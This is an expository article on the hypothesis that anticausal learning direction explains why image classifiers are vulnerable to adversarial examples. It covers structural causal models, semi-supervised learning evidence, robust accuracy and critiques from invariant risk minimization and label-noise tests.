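# Causal and anticausal learning direction as an explanation of adversarial vulnerability

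## Causal direction, structural models and adversarial examples

In causal learning, a machine-learning model predicts an effect from its cause, as when it estimates a town's temperature from its altitude. In anticausal learning, the model infers a cause from its effect, as when it infers which digit a writer meant from an image of the handwriting. Bernhard Schölkopf and several co-authors have proposed that the anticausal direction helps to explain why image classifiers can give a wrong answer when an image is changed too slightly for a person to notice.

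Here x is the model's input and y is what the model predicts, whichever causes the other. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the same notation. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) instead uses X for the cause and Y for the effect, so in its notation an image classifier predicts X from Y.

### Structural causal models and the two factorisations

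A structural causal model is a set of variables, each assigned by a function of its direct causes and independent noise. For the altitude A and average temperature T of a town, the model has two lines:

A := U

T := f(A, V)

U stands for whatever shaped the land, and V for everything other than altitude that affects the temperature, such as wind and cloud. The function f and the noise V together form the mechanism that turns altitude into temperature. U and V must be statistically independent; if some outside factor affected both, it would belong in the model as a third variable. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains why the model uses ":=" instead of an equals sign. Solving an ordinary equation for A can sometimes give a correct formula, but that formula would not describe how towns get their altitude.

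Probability theory on its own has no such asymmetry. For any two variables, the joint distribution (the probability of each combination of values) splits into a product in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Both are always correct, but only one matches the causal mechanisms. Suppose half the towns in one country are at high altitude, but only a fifth in another. The atmosphere works the same way in both countries, so in each a high town is cold with probability 0.8 and a low town with probability 0.2.

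| Quantity | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of towns that lie high | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability of cold, given high | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of cold, given low | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of towns that are cold | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Probability of high, given cold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of high, given warm | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Starting from altitude or from temperature gives the same joint distribution. In the second country, the share of towns both high and cold is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 by the first route and 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16 by the second. But moving from one country to the other changes only one number in the top half of the table and every number in the bottom half. The atmosphere produces p(T|A), whereas p(A|T) is a by-product of the atmosphere and of where people built. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and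 Switzerland. The altitudes differ between the countries, but the dependence of temperature on altitude should stay roughly the same. Schölkopf calls the product that follows the mechanisms the causal, or disentangled, factorisation.

### Interventions

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) for it. In a structural causal model, an intervention replaces the assignment for that variable. For example, artificially cooling a town replaces T := f(A, V) with T := cold, so temperature T no longer depends on altitude A.

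Observing a variable and setting it can therefore give different probabilities for another variable. In the second country, finding that a town is cold raises the probability that it lies high from 0.2 to p(A = high | T = cold) = 0.5. Cooling the town artificially leaves that probability at p(A = high | do(T = cold)) = 0.2. Observing altitude and setting it give the same probabilities for temperature in this model, because altitude affects temperature only through f and no third variable links them. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives an everyday example, in which open umbrellas are good evidence of rain but closing them does not stop it.

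Interventions can also be used to define cause. A variable X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X such that setting X to one gives a different distribution of Y from setting it to the other. By this definition, altitude has a causal effect on temperature, but not the reverse. An intervention can also be "soft", meaning that it changes the function or the noise in one line of the model, but the variable still depends on its causes instead of being set to a fixed value.

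### Causal, anticausal and confounded tasks

A prediction task is causal if the input causes the thing predicted, and anticausal if the thing predicted causes the input. Predicting a town's temperature from its altitude is causal, and predicting its altitude from its temperature is anticausal, even though both tasks can use the same table of towns. Science and engineering have many causal tasks. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) gives the example of predicting a crystal's conductivity or energy from its structure and composition.

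In the 2012 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal tasks ubiquitous in machine learning. Their example is handwritten digit recognition. A person's intention to write a 7 causes movements that leave an image on the paper, and a classifier infers the 7 from the image. Medical diagnosis similarly infers disease from symptoms. A recent example is *Multi-Task Anti-Causal Learning for Reconstructing Urban Events from Residents' Reports* (2026), which estimates the number of events in a city from residents' complaints about them, given that some residents report more readily than others.

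In a confounded task, neither variable causes the other, and a third variable causes both. Countries that eat more chocolate per head win more Nobel prizes per head, probably because wealthier countries spend more on both chocolate and research. Chocolate consumption can therefore help predict prizes, but a government that handed out chocolate would have no reason to expect more laureates. Kilbertus and colleagues set confounding aside for simplicity, though they note that confounded tasks share some features with anticausal ones.

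With two variables, no amount of passively collected data can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* illustrates this with two genes whose activity correlates equally with some trait of an organism. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. The two scatter plots look alike, but switching off gene A reduces the trait and switching off gene B doesn't affect it. Some assumptions do make it possible to distinguish cause from effect. For example, if the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise, no model of that form fits the data in the opposite direction, barring exceptions such as a linear function with Gaussian noise.

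Otherwise, one has to know how the data was produced to determine the causal direction. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) classifies language tasks by whether the input was the cause or the effect when the data was collected. If annotators read a text and then labelled it, the text caused the label and the task is causal. Machine translation often has no single direction, because its training sets mix pairs in which the input was the original with pairs in which it was the translation. The direction is also hard to determine for photographs labelled after they were taken, and researchers dispute whether classifying them is anticausal.

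### The independent mechanisms principle

The table of towns relied on the assumption that the atmosphere stays the same when the mix of altitudes changes. The independent mechanisms principle generalizes this. For two variables, it is the assumption that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect. In the 2021 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues separate the principle into a part about influence, that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and a part about information, that knowing one mechanism does not help anyone work out another.

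A small calculation illustrates the informational part. Let the cause c be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the effect be e := c². The cause's distribution contains no information about the squaring. The effect's density is 1/(2√e), which is concentrated near zero and equals the slope of √e, the function that leads back from effect to cause. So the effect's distribution contains information about the backward function. Schölkopf reports a more general version for increasing functions from the unit interval onto itself: if the cause's distribution is independent of the forward slope, the effect's distribution depends on the slope of the inverse, except in the trivial case where the function leaves its input unchanged.

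This asymmetry affects semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of p(x). In a causal task, p(x) is the distribution of the cause and, by the principle, contains no information about p(y|x), so the extra inputs should not help the model estimate p(y|x). In an anticausal task, p(x) is the distribution of the effect, and the extra inputs may help.

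The principle of independent mechanisms allows variables to be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are because a mechanism connects them. The principle is also not logically necessary. Schölkopf's extreme counterexample is a virtual-reality headset that tracks the wearer's head and redraws the scene to match, so that what the eye receives depends on the viewpoint by design. Even where the principle holds, a trained model can be wrong on new inputs. For example, the true p(y|x) may carry over from one country to another, but a model fitted mostly to lowland towns may still predict poorly at high altitude.

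The most important omission for adversarial examples is a limit on steepness, because a mechanism can be independent of the distribution of its inputs and still respond sharply to a tiny change in them. Kilbertus and colleagues add a separate, informal premise that universal continuous laws govern the world. They also believe that learning algorithms can approximately identify such laws from data.

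### Discriminative and generative classifiers

A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, directly. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how each class produces inputs, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates the difference between discriminative and generative learning with the task of telling German from Portuguese. A discriminative learner needs only the features that differ, whereas a generative learner would have to learn to speak both languages. The extra learning is useful because a generative model of stars and galaxies can flag a quasar as unlike anything it was trained on, while a discriminative model might label it a star or a galaxy with near certainty.

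For a long time, most practitioners saw little reason to model the inputs when they only needed to predict labels. In 2001, Ng and Jordan tested that consensus in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* by fitting the same family of models in two ways: naive Bayes, which is generative, and logistic regression, which is discriminative. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well. But naive Bayes can approach its own, higher error limit with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of input features, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of features. Naive Bayes can therefore be more accurate on small training sets. More recent work uses far stronger models of the input. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and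 autoregressive models, which generate text one piece at a time.

An engineer can choose either kind of classifier, but causal direction depends only on how the data arose. Classifying handwritten digits is an anticausal task whichever kind one trains. One can also fit a generative classifier to a causal task, but it will then model p(x|y), a distribution that no mechanism in the world produces.

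Causal direction can still be a reason to choose a generative model over a discriminative one. In an anticausal task p(x|y) is the mechanism, so Schölkopf and colleagues advised in 2012 that it is generally better to model p(x|y) first and obtain p(y|x) by Bayes' rule. The table illustrates the benefit for the anticausal task of guessing altitude from temperature. A discriminative model trained in the first country has learned that a cold town lies high with probability 0.8, which is wrong in the second. A generative model has instead learned that a high town is cold with probability 0.8 and a low town with probability 0.2, which holds in both countries. Given that the share of high towns in the second country is 0.2, it computes the correct probability, (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, without retraining. *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors* (2024) found a related result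 in a simple setting with one binary target and two continuous predictors, where the same data and fitting principle led to logistic regression under the causal assumption and to linear discriminant analysis, a generative method, under the anticausal one.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model makes a mistake even though the right answer has not changed. Schölkopf describes such attacks as tiny, targeted violations of the assumption behind most learning theory that training and test data are drawn independently from the same distribution. The errors can be dangerous, as when a system mistakes one traffic sign for another.

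To compare models, researchers need to say how large an alteration they allow. A norm-bounded perturbation is an alteration whose size, measured by a fixed distance on the input, stays within a set limit. Two common measures are the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

For example, a classifier might take images of 100 grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. One cat picture scores 3. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with weight +1 by 0.04 and brightens each pixel with weight −1 by 0.04. No pixel changes by more than 4% of its range, but the score falls by 100 × 0.04 = 4, to −1, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".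 Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.4. The choice of distance also matters. The attack has an L∞ size of 0.04 and an L2 size of 0.4. If the attacker instead made a change of the same L2 size to a single pixel, the score would fall by only 0.4 and the classifier would still answer "cat".

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. Suppose the classifier is given ten cat pictures. Before any attack, it gets one wrong and the other nine score 0.5, 0.8, 2, 3, 3.5, 5, 6, 8 and 9, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. An L∞ limit of 0.01 lets the attacker lower any score by 1, which leaves seven pictures correct and a robust accuracy of 70%. A limit of 0.04 lets the attacker lower any score by 4, so only the four pictures that score above 4 stay correct and robust accuracy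 is 40%. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the distance and limit used.

The worst attack on this toy classifier can be worked out by hand. For a large neural network, researchers usually have to search for the worst attack and may not find it. The robust accuracy they measure is therefore an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack could lower it. In 2019, Schölkopf described a race in which new attacks appeared shortly after each new defence. For that reason, evaluators put most trust in adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested.

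The phrase "although the right answer has not changed" also needs care. Researchers working with images normally assume that a small enough perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, so they limit the perturbation's size instead of judging the class each time. In a causal task, this assumption can fail however small the perturbation is, because changing the cause changes the effect. If a town were ten metres higher, for example, its true temperature would be slightly lower. A fair test of a model that predicts temperature from altitude therefore has to compare its output with the true temperature at the new altitude.

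## The hypothesis and the four predictions it makes

Schölkopf and colleagues began with the problem of classifiers that fail when circumstances change, not with adversarial examples. Schölkopf dates the start of the work to around 2009 or 2010 and to an "urban legend" about a neural network that learned to classify tanks. The network seemed accurate, but it relied on something like the weather or the time of day, which matched the type of tank only because of how the photographs were collected. Schölkopf hoped that a classifier that used causal mechanisms would still work when such conditions changed. The group then noticed that many classifiers cannot predict from causes, because their inputs are effects of what they predict.

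The main prediction of "On Causal and Anticausal Learning" (2012) was about semi-supervised learning. The paper does not mention adversarial examples, which researchers first described in deep neural networks in 2013.

### Semi-supervised learning as a precedent

The independent mechanisms principle implies that extra unlabelled inputs should be useless in a causal task but may be useful in an anticausal one. In digit recognition, for example, people who mean to write a 1 and people who mean to write a 7 produce two clusters of images, and unlabelled images reveal where the clusters lie. If each cluster contains only one digit, a few labels are enough to show which digit that is. Semi-supervised methods commonly assume that points in the same cluster share a class, or that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few points. Schölkopf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that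 both assumptions link p(x) to p(y|x), which the principle rules out in causal tasks.

Schölkopf presented the prediction in a lecture before the group had tested it. To test it, the group sorted each dataset into one of three categories (causal, anticausal or confounded, and unclear) and then re-analysed other researchers' published results.

| Published results | Causal datasets | Anticausal or confounded datasets |
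|---|---|---|
| 8 benchmark datasets, 11 semi-supervised methods | 1 dataset, no significant gain | Gains on most |
| 26 datasets from a public repository, self-training added to 6 classifiers | 3 datasets, no significant gain | Gains on several |
| 31 regression datasets | 9 datasets, usually little gain (p = 0.6523) | 7 datasets, error fell on all (p = 0.0156) |

In self-training, a classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and then trains on its own labels. This allowed a cleaner comparison than the benchmark, where the semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the classifiers they were compared with.

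The results fit the prediction, but they include only thirteen causal datasets, and the group describes its sorting of the classification datasets as subjective. The p-value of 0.0156 is the smallest possible for this test with seven datasets. The nine causal regression datasets show no clear benefit, though a sample that small could miss a modest one. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, only narrowly accepted the paper, but gave it an honourable mention in its Test of Time Award ten years later, in 2022.

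*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) made the same comparison using published results on language tasks. Unlabelled data raised performance by an average of 0.04 points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal cases (p = 0.011). The causal cases had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so there were some sizeable gains and losses despite the near-zero average.

In a controlled experiment from the same paper, the researchers encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They then added noise to either the English or the encrypted text, which made the noisy side the effect. Unlabelled data improved translation from effect to cause by 38 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct text, but improved translation from cause to effect by only 2 to 4 points. The effect-to-cause models had more room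 to improve, since they began at about 8 points against 17 to 19 for the cause-to-effect models, but their final scores were also much higher, at about 46 against 21.

Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Schölkopf narrowed the original claim in *Connections to Machine Learning, I*, a chapter of their 2017 textbook. In a causal task, knowing p(x) does not help to predict y at one particular x, but it can still lower a model's average error. Suppose temperature falls with altitude along a curve, and an engineer can fit only a straight line. The line cannot match the curve everywhere, but unlabelled altitudes show where most towns lie, and therefore where the line should fit best. Later work goes beyond purely causal and purely anticausal tasks. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) covers inputs that include both causes and effects of the label, and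 Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, allow for more complicated causal structures.

This record is a reason to think that causal direction affects how a learning problem behaves, but it supports a claim about adversarial examples only indirectly. Semi-supervised learning depends on whether p(x) contains information about p(y|x), while robustness depends on whether p(y|x) stays correct when x changes. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* has one result that bears more closely on robustness. When researchers adapted language models to a new kind of text, performance rose by an average of 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). The paper had predicted a larger gain for causal tasks, on the grounds that their mechanism carries over. But a smaller gain was also plausible, since a model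 that had learned a stable mechanism should need less adapting.

### From "impossible" to "harder to find"

In 2019, Schölkopf credited the hypothesis about adversarial examples to his 2017 ICML talk, *Causal Learning*, and to his 2018 paper with Kilbertus and Parascandolo. In the talk's abstract, he makes the general claim that causal models are more robust to changes in real-world datasets. He lists semi-supervised learning and fairness among the applications, but not adversarial examples, so the attribution to the talk rests on the later citations.

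Kilbertus and colleagues wrote in 2018 that every demonstration of adversarial examples they knew of was in an anticausal task, except for one attack on a variational autoencoder. This kind of model has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Kilbertus and colleagues argued that the attack had targeted the encoder, which infers causes from effects. Their observation is weak evidence because they do not report any failed attempts to attack causal models.

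They also described a procedure that "cannot be fooled". It assumes that the classifier can run the true, deterministic mechanism and that the number of possible causes is finite. Given an image, the classifier runs the mechanism on one cause after another until the output matches the image, then returns that cause's label. For photographs, this would mean rendering every object in a library from every angle.

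The guarantee is limited in two ways. First, a hastily written 1 and a hastily written 7 can produce the same image, and the search may then return the wrong digit. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that such ambiguity does not occur. Second, an image with altered pixels may match no cause exactly, and the procedure would then decline to classify it. They count that as correct behaviour, but it would be a failure under robust accuracy, which requires the right class.

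Schölkopf stated the hypothesis most strongly in 2019, writing that in causal tasks adversarial examples should be "impossible, or at least harder to find". In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues kept only "harder to find" and added in a footnote that attacks may still exploit a model's imperfect approximation of a causal mechanism (a structural equation). In 2022, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* discussed adversarial examples in its passage on robustness but did not claim that causal tasks resist them.

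The change of wording affects what could refute the hypothesis. A single genuine adversarial example in a causal task would refute the claim that such examples are impossible. It would not refute the weaker claim that they are harder to find, since a defender could blame the model for approximating the mechanism badly. Only a comparison between causal and anticausal tasks can test the weaker claim.

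### The argument in four premises

Schölkopf and the various co-authors give the argument in a few sentences of prose. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. A mechanism stays the same when an intervention changes its input.
2. A model that approximates a mechanism inherits this stability.
3. In an anticausal task, p(y|x) is not a mechanism.
4. An adversarial attack is an intervention on x.

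In a causal task, p(y|x) is the mechanism that produces y from x. When an attacker changes x, the mechanism still gives the right answer for the new x, and a model that approximates it should too. In an anticausal task, p(y|x) is not a mechanism, so it isn't guaranteed to give the right answer for the new x.

The argument is therefore a better explanation of why causal models should be robust than of why anticausal models should be fragile. An anticausal classifier might still be robust, for instance because its classes look very different from each other. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that some anticausal mappings are as easy to express, learn and compute as their causal counterparts. They add that inferring only a broad property of the cause, such as which digit someone meant to write, can be much easier than inferring the whole cause.

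Premise 1 is close to a definition, since an intervention leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Premise 4 is plausible for images, because an attacker edits the pixels after the world has produced them. Schölkopf describes attacks as interventions optimised to reveal that the anticausal p(y|x) is not robust.

Premise 3 is also widely accepted. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to inferring a writer's sentiment from a text, where p(y|x) shifts with the share of positive texts. But an attacker who alters one image does not change how common each class is, so attackers are exploiting a different problem. The hypothesis therefore needs a separate explanation of what goes wrong when someone changes an effect directly.

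Premise 2 is the most doubtful, because training usually makes a model accurate on average, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Kilbertus and colleagues call it an "intuitive belief" that models identify the underlying mechanism instead of merely imitating it on the training data.

Suppose towns are evenly spread between 0 and 2,000 metres, and a model predicts their temperatures perfectly except in a band one metre wide, where it is wrong by 20 degrees. Its average error is 20 × 1/2,000 = 0.01 degrees, so an ordinary test would probably miss the flaw. An attacker who could shift a town's altitude by a metre could reach the band only from right beside it. But when a model has thousands of input variables instead of one, a region that contains almost none of the data can lie a short distance from nearly every data point.

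If the model were instead within half a degree of the truth at every altitude, no attack could push its error above half a degree, even if its predictions varied sharply between neighbouring altitudes. Premise 2 therefore holds for a model that is accurate everywhere but can fail for one that is accurate only on average.

The 2021 footnote acknowledges this gap. When a small change in input sharply changes a causal model's output, either the mechanism itself is steep or the model approximates it poorly. If the mechanism is steep, the true answer has changed too, so the altered input is not an adversarial example. If the approximation is poor, the model has a defect that an anticausal model can also have. Defending even the weak wording requires arguing that models approximate mechanisms more accurately than they approximate p(y|x) in anticausal tasks.

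Kilbertus and colleagues base such an argument on the fact that well-behaved functions often have complicated inverses. For example, multiplying two primes is easy, but no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover large primes from their product. In the encryption experiment, the causal models scored higher than the anticausal models when trained on labelled pairs alone. They lost that lead once the anticausal models could also use unlabelled text, so an initial advantage in learning need not last.

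### Deriving the predictions

Four predictions follow from the hypothesis, some with the help of extra assumptions:

1. Attacks work by changing effects of the label.
2. Even the best anticausal classifier is fragile.
3. Causal tasks have fewer adversarial examples.
4. Generative classifiers are more robust.

Schölkopf and the co-authors state predictions 3 and 4 themselves. Predictions 1 and 2 are inferences from their reasoning.

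An image classifier predicts the class from its effects, such as the shape of an animal's ears. An attacker can alter these effects without changing the class, just as closing umbrellas does not stop the rain. This gives prediction 1. If the inputs were causes of the class, altering them would tend to change the class too, and an accurate model's prediction would change with it.

Schölkopf makes a related point about credit scoring. Applicants can raise their scores by paying off debt or by moving to a richer neighbourhood. Paying off debt probably makes them more likely to repay a loan, so the higher score is justified, but moving probably doesn't. An address is not an effect of repayment either. More plausibly, both depend on wealth, so prediction 1 should extend to features that merely share a cause with the label.

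It would count against prediction 1 if attacks mostly exploited features unrelated to the label, such as accidental patterns a model picked up from a small training set. Researchers could also test the prediction on a model whose inputs include both causes and effects of the label. It would fail if changes to the causes produced as many errors as equally large changes to the effects, with each answer judged against the correct label for the altered case.

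Prediction 2 is that even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on a known data distribution, is fragile. Schölkopf locates the weakness in p(y|x) itself, and if p(y|x) is non-robust, learning it perfectly does not help. Neither more data nor a larger network would then fix the problem. The four premises only remove a guarantee, so they do not establish this prediction on their own. It also needs the claim that tiny changes in an effect can imply large changes in the inferred cause, which Kilbertus and colleagues support by comparison with ill-posed inverse problems.

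Researchers can test prediction 2 by generating artificial images from a distribution they know exactly, which lets them compute the Bayes-optimal classifier. If that classifier is robust and a network trained on the same images is not, the network's vulnerability comes from how it learned, not from the anticausal direction. One such case would not be decisive, because Kilbertus and colleagues allow for well-behaved anticausal tasks. But if this were the usual result for realistic images, causal direction would explain little about why trained networks are fragile.

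Prediction 3 applies premises 1, 2 and 4 to causal tasks. Testing its weak form requires a careful comparison, because causal and anticausal tasks often differ in other ways. A model that predicts temperature from altitude has one input, while an image classifier has thousands, and small changes to many inputs can add up to a large one. A fair study would match the number of inputs, the amount of data, the type of model and accuracy before any attack. It would also need a perturbation limit that is equally strict in both tasks, and a way to find the true effect at each altered input. If causal models still lost as much accuracy under attack as anticausal ones, prediction 3 would be wrong.

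Prediction 4 comes from the group's 2012 advice to use generative models in anticausal tasks. In those tasks p(x|y) is the mechanism, so a generative classifier should share its stability. In 2019 Schölkopf cited early support from analysis by synthesis, a method that classifies an image by modelling how each class could have produced it. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) contains a similar conjecture, that robustness comes from faithfully modelling how labels produce features.

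The premises support prediction 4 less directly than prediction 3. The mechanism p(x|y) is stable when someone intervenes on its input, the class, but an attacker intervenes on its output, the image. Prediction 4 therefore also assumes that a slightly altered picture of a cat is still more likely given the class "cat" than given the class "teapot". This is plausible for a perfect model of cats and teapots, but a learned model may assign inaccurate probabilities to images unlike those it trained on.

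Prediction 4 would fail if generative classifiers were no more robust to adaptive attacks with the same limit than discriminative classifiers of similar ordinary accuracy. Even a clear advantage would support the causal explanation only if it came from modelling p(x|y) rather than from another feature of the classifier, such as added noise that blurs small perturbations or makes attacks harder to compute.

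## Whether image classification runs from effect to cause

The anticausal direction can explain why image classifiers are fragile only if image classification is anticausal. The standard example is handwritten digits, where the writer's intention causes the image. Kilbertus and colleagues use this example but admit that it is highly idealized. The example also covers only how the images arise, but the causal direction depends on where the dataset's labels come from.

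### Three ways to collect the same digits

In 2021, Schölkopf and Locatello and their co-authors described three ways to produce a set of labelled digits, building on an example in *Elements of Causal Inference* by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017):

- Dictation: an experimenter tells a writer which digit to write. The label causes the image, so predicting the label from the image is anticausal.
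- Self-recording: the writer chooses a digit, writes it and notes down which one it was. The writer's intention causes both the image and the label, so the task is confounded.
- Annotation: a person looks at finished images and labels them. The image causes the label, so the task is causal.

Dictation, self-recording and annotation can all produce exactly the same data. Suppose the only digits are 1 and 7, and every image shows either a straight stroke or a bent one. Under dictation, the experimenter asks for each digit half the time, and the writer draws a straight stroke for 90% of the 1s and 10% of the 7s. Under self-recording, the writer picks each digit half the time, draws straight strokes at the same rates and always records the digit honestly. Under annotation, half the images show a straight stroke, and the annotator answers "1" for 90% of the straight strokes and 10% of the bent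 ones. In all three cases, 45% of the examples are straight strokes labelled 1, 45% are bent strokes labelled 7, and the other two combinations make up 5% each.

The three methods differ only when someone intervenes:

| Collection method | Label is 1, given a straight stroke | Stroke is straight, after setting the label to 7 | Label is 1, after setting the stroke to straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
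| Self-recording | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Annotation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the label is the experimenter's request, changing it changes what the writer draws. Changing a label that the writer noted down after drawing has no effect on the image. Altering the image affects the label only if an annotator assigns the label afterwards by looking at the image.

A larger sample would only estimate the same four percentages more precisely, but data collected under different conditions might help. If the mix of digits changed and p(image|label) stayed the same while p(label|image) shifted, annotation would be a poor explanation. The data would still not distinguish dictation from self-recording.

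### Labels that people give to pictures

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) makes the case for treating image classification as causal. It ends with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, one of whom, Eric, disagrees with Schölkopf about digit recognition. Eric argues that a classifier learns to predict human annotations from pixels, and so imitates how people name what they see in a picture. Dataset builders often ask several people to label each picture so that the label depends as little as possible on who labeled it. If annotators everywhere respond to the same pixels in nearly the same way, p(y|x) is a stable mechanism. The same claim appears outside the dialogue, in the caption of a diagram.

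The other student, Irma, concludes that this explains why ordinary training works so well on annotated data. Yet the same paper opens with a classifier that fails to recognise cows on a beach, because most cows in its training photographs stood in green pastures. The two claims are compatible if p(y|x) is stable, in that people would still call the animal on the beach a cow, but the model has not learned it. Irma suggests that training favours simple solutions, and that a large green texture is easier to detect than a cow. If adversarial examples arise in a similar way, they would be a result of training, and causal direction would play no part.

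Eric's argument does not apply to every labelled image. Irma mentions an X-ray labelled from a biopsy of the same patient. Retouching the X-ray would not change the biopsy result, because the tumour causes both. If a radiologist had labelled the X-ray by reading it, retouching it first could have changed the label. The same X-rays can therefore belong to a causal task or a confounded one, depending on how they were labelled.

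*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes that hidden factors, which it calls Nature Variables, cause both the image and the label, and it rejects both the causal and the anticausal view. If the labels capture the hidden factors almost without error, the labels can stand in for those factors, and the task becomes effectively anticausal.

A cat in front of a camera is a cause of both the photograph and the label "cat", but if annotators see only the photograph, the cat affects the label only through the photograph. The paper instead assumes that the hidden factors affect the label by a separate route, so that the image has no influence on it. Yet if someone edits the photograph before the annotators see it, they may give a different label even though the cat and the lighting were the same. The separate route better describes a photographer who tags pictures from memory.

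The paper also argues that changing an image changes its label and changing a label changes the image, which would form a loop unless something hidden caused both. But the two effects occur under different ways of collecting data, so there is no loop to explain. The label controls the image when someone produces an image for a given label (dictation), and the image controls the label when someone labels an existing image (annotation).

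The reply is more convincing as a point about what annotators do. Annotators label a picture by working out what object produced it, so a network that imitates them must also infer a cause from its effect. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* accordingly divides a classifier into a part that recovers the hidden factors from the image and a part that turns them into a label, and attributes adversarial examples to errors in the first part. On this account, annotation is a mechanism in the formal sense, which contradicts premise 3 for annotated data, but the network still has to solve an inverse problem.

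The paper also treats adversarial examples as evidence against the causal view, arguing that a mapping from a cause to its effect should not be so easy to fool. But attackers fool the network's mapping, not the annotators'. The argument would also make prediction 3, that causal tasks have fewer adversarial examples, impossible to refute, because any task found to have adversarial examples would no longer count as causal.

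### A test that adds noise to the labels

Evidence about causal direction therefore has to come from somewhere other than robustness. One candidate is the success of semi-supervised learning on images, since unlabelled inputs should not help in a causal task. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation*, turned this asymmetry into a test called RoCA, which checks whether the inputs carry information about the labels even when some labels are wrong. It has four steps:

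1. An algorithm sorts the inputs into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the labels.
2. Each cluster gets one class as its pseudo-label, matched so that pseudo-labels and recorded labels agree as often as possible.
3. The researchers randomly change a growing share of the recorded labels, at 20 average noise levels between 0 and 0.5.
4. At each level they measure how often the pseudo-labels disagree with the changed labels, and they fit a straight line to the results.

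They repeat the procedure 30 times. If the average slope differs significantly from zero, the verdict is "anticausal", and otherwise it is "causal".

With two classes, pseudo-labels that are no better than guesses disagree with half the recorded labels. Flipping 30% of the recorded labels leaves that rate unchanged, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the pseudo-labels disagree with 10% of the recorded labels, the same flipping raises disagreement to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34.

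The chance of a flip also has to vary between inputs. If pseudo-labels are always right in one half of the data and always wrong in the other, their overall error rate is 50%, and uniform flipping would leave it at 50%. Flipping 10% of the labels in the half where the pseudo-labels are right and 40% in the other half gives an error rate of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35, which reveals the pattern.

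Yao and colleagues tried the test on 19 non-image datasets, each in ten versions with different kinds and amounts of label error. It was correct in 96.2% of cases for the 13 anticausal datasets, but in only 51.6% for the six causal ones. It outperformed the ten existing methods they compared it with, the best of which reached 78.3% on the anticausal datasets and 40.0% on the causal ones.

The result was "anticausal" for all three image datasets: CIFAR-10, with 60,000 small photographs in ten classes; CIFAR-10N, with the same photographs and five new sets of labels from online workers; and Clothing1M, with a million pictures of clothes from shopping websites.

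These results are weak evidence because the test has low accuracy on causal datasets. It classified 96.2% of the anticausal cases as anticausal, but also 48.4% of the causal ones, so an anticausal result is only about twice as likely for an anticausal dataset as for a causal one. If the same rates held for images, an anticausal result would raise the probability that an image dataset is anticausal from one half to about two-thirds.

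The table of towns shows how the test can go wrong. In the first country, sorting towns by altitude and matching "high" with "cold" gives a disagreement of 20%, and flipping 30% of the labels raises it to 38%. The test would classify this task as anticausal, although altitude causes temperature. Yao and colleagues prove that the slope is zero for causal datasets, but they assume that the clusters predict the label no better than chance. The independent mechanisms principle does not imply this, because a mechanism can produce different outcomes in different clusters, and the matching step uses the recorded labels to pair each cluster with an outcome.

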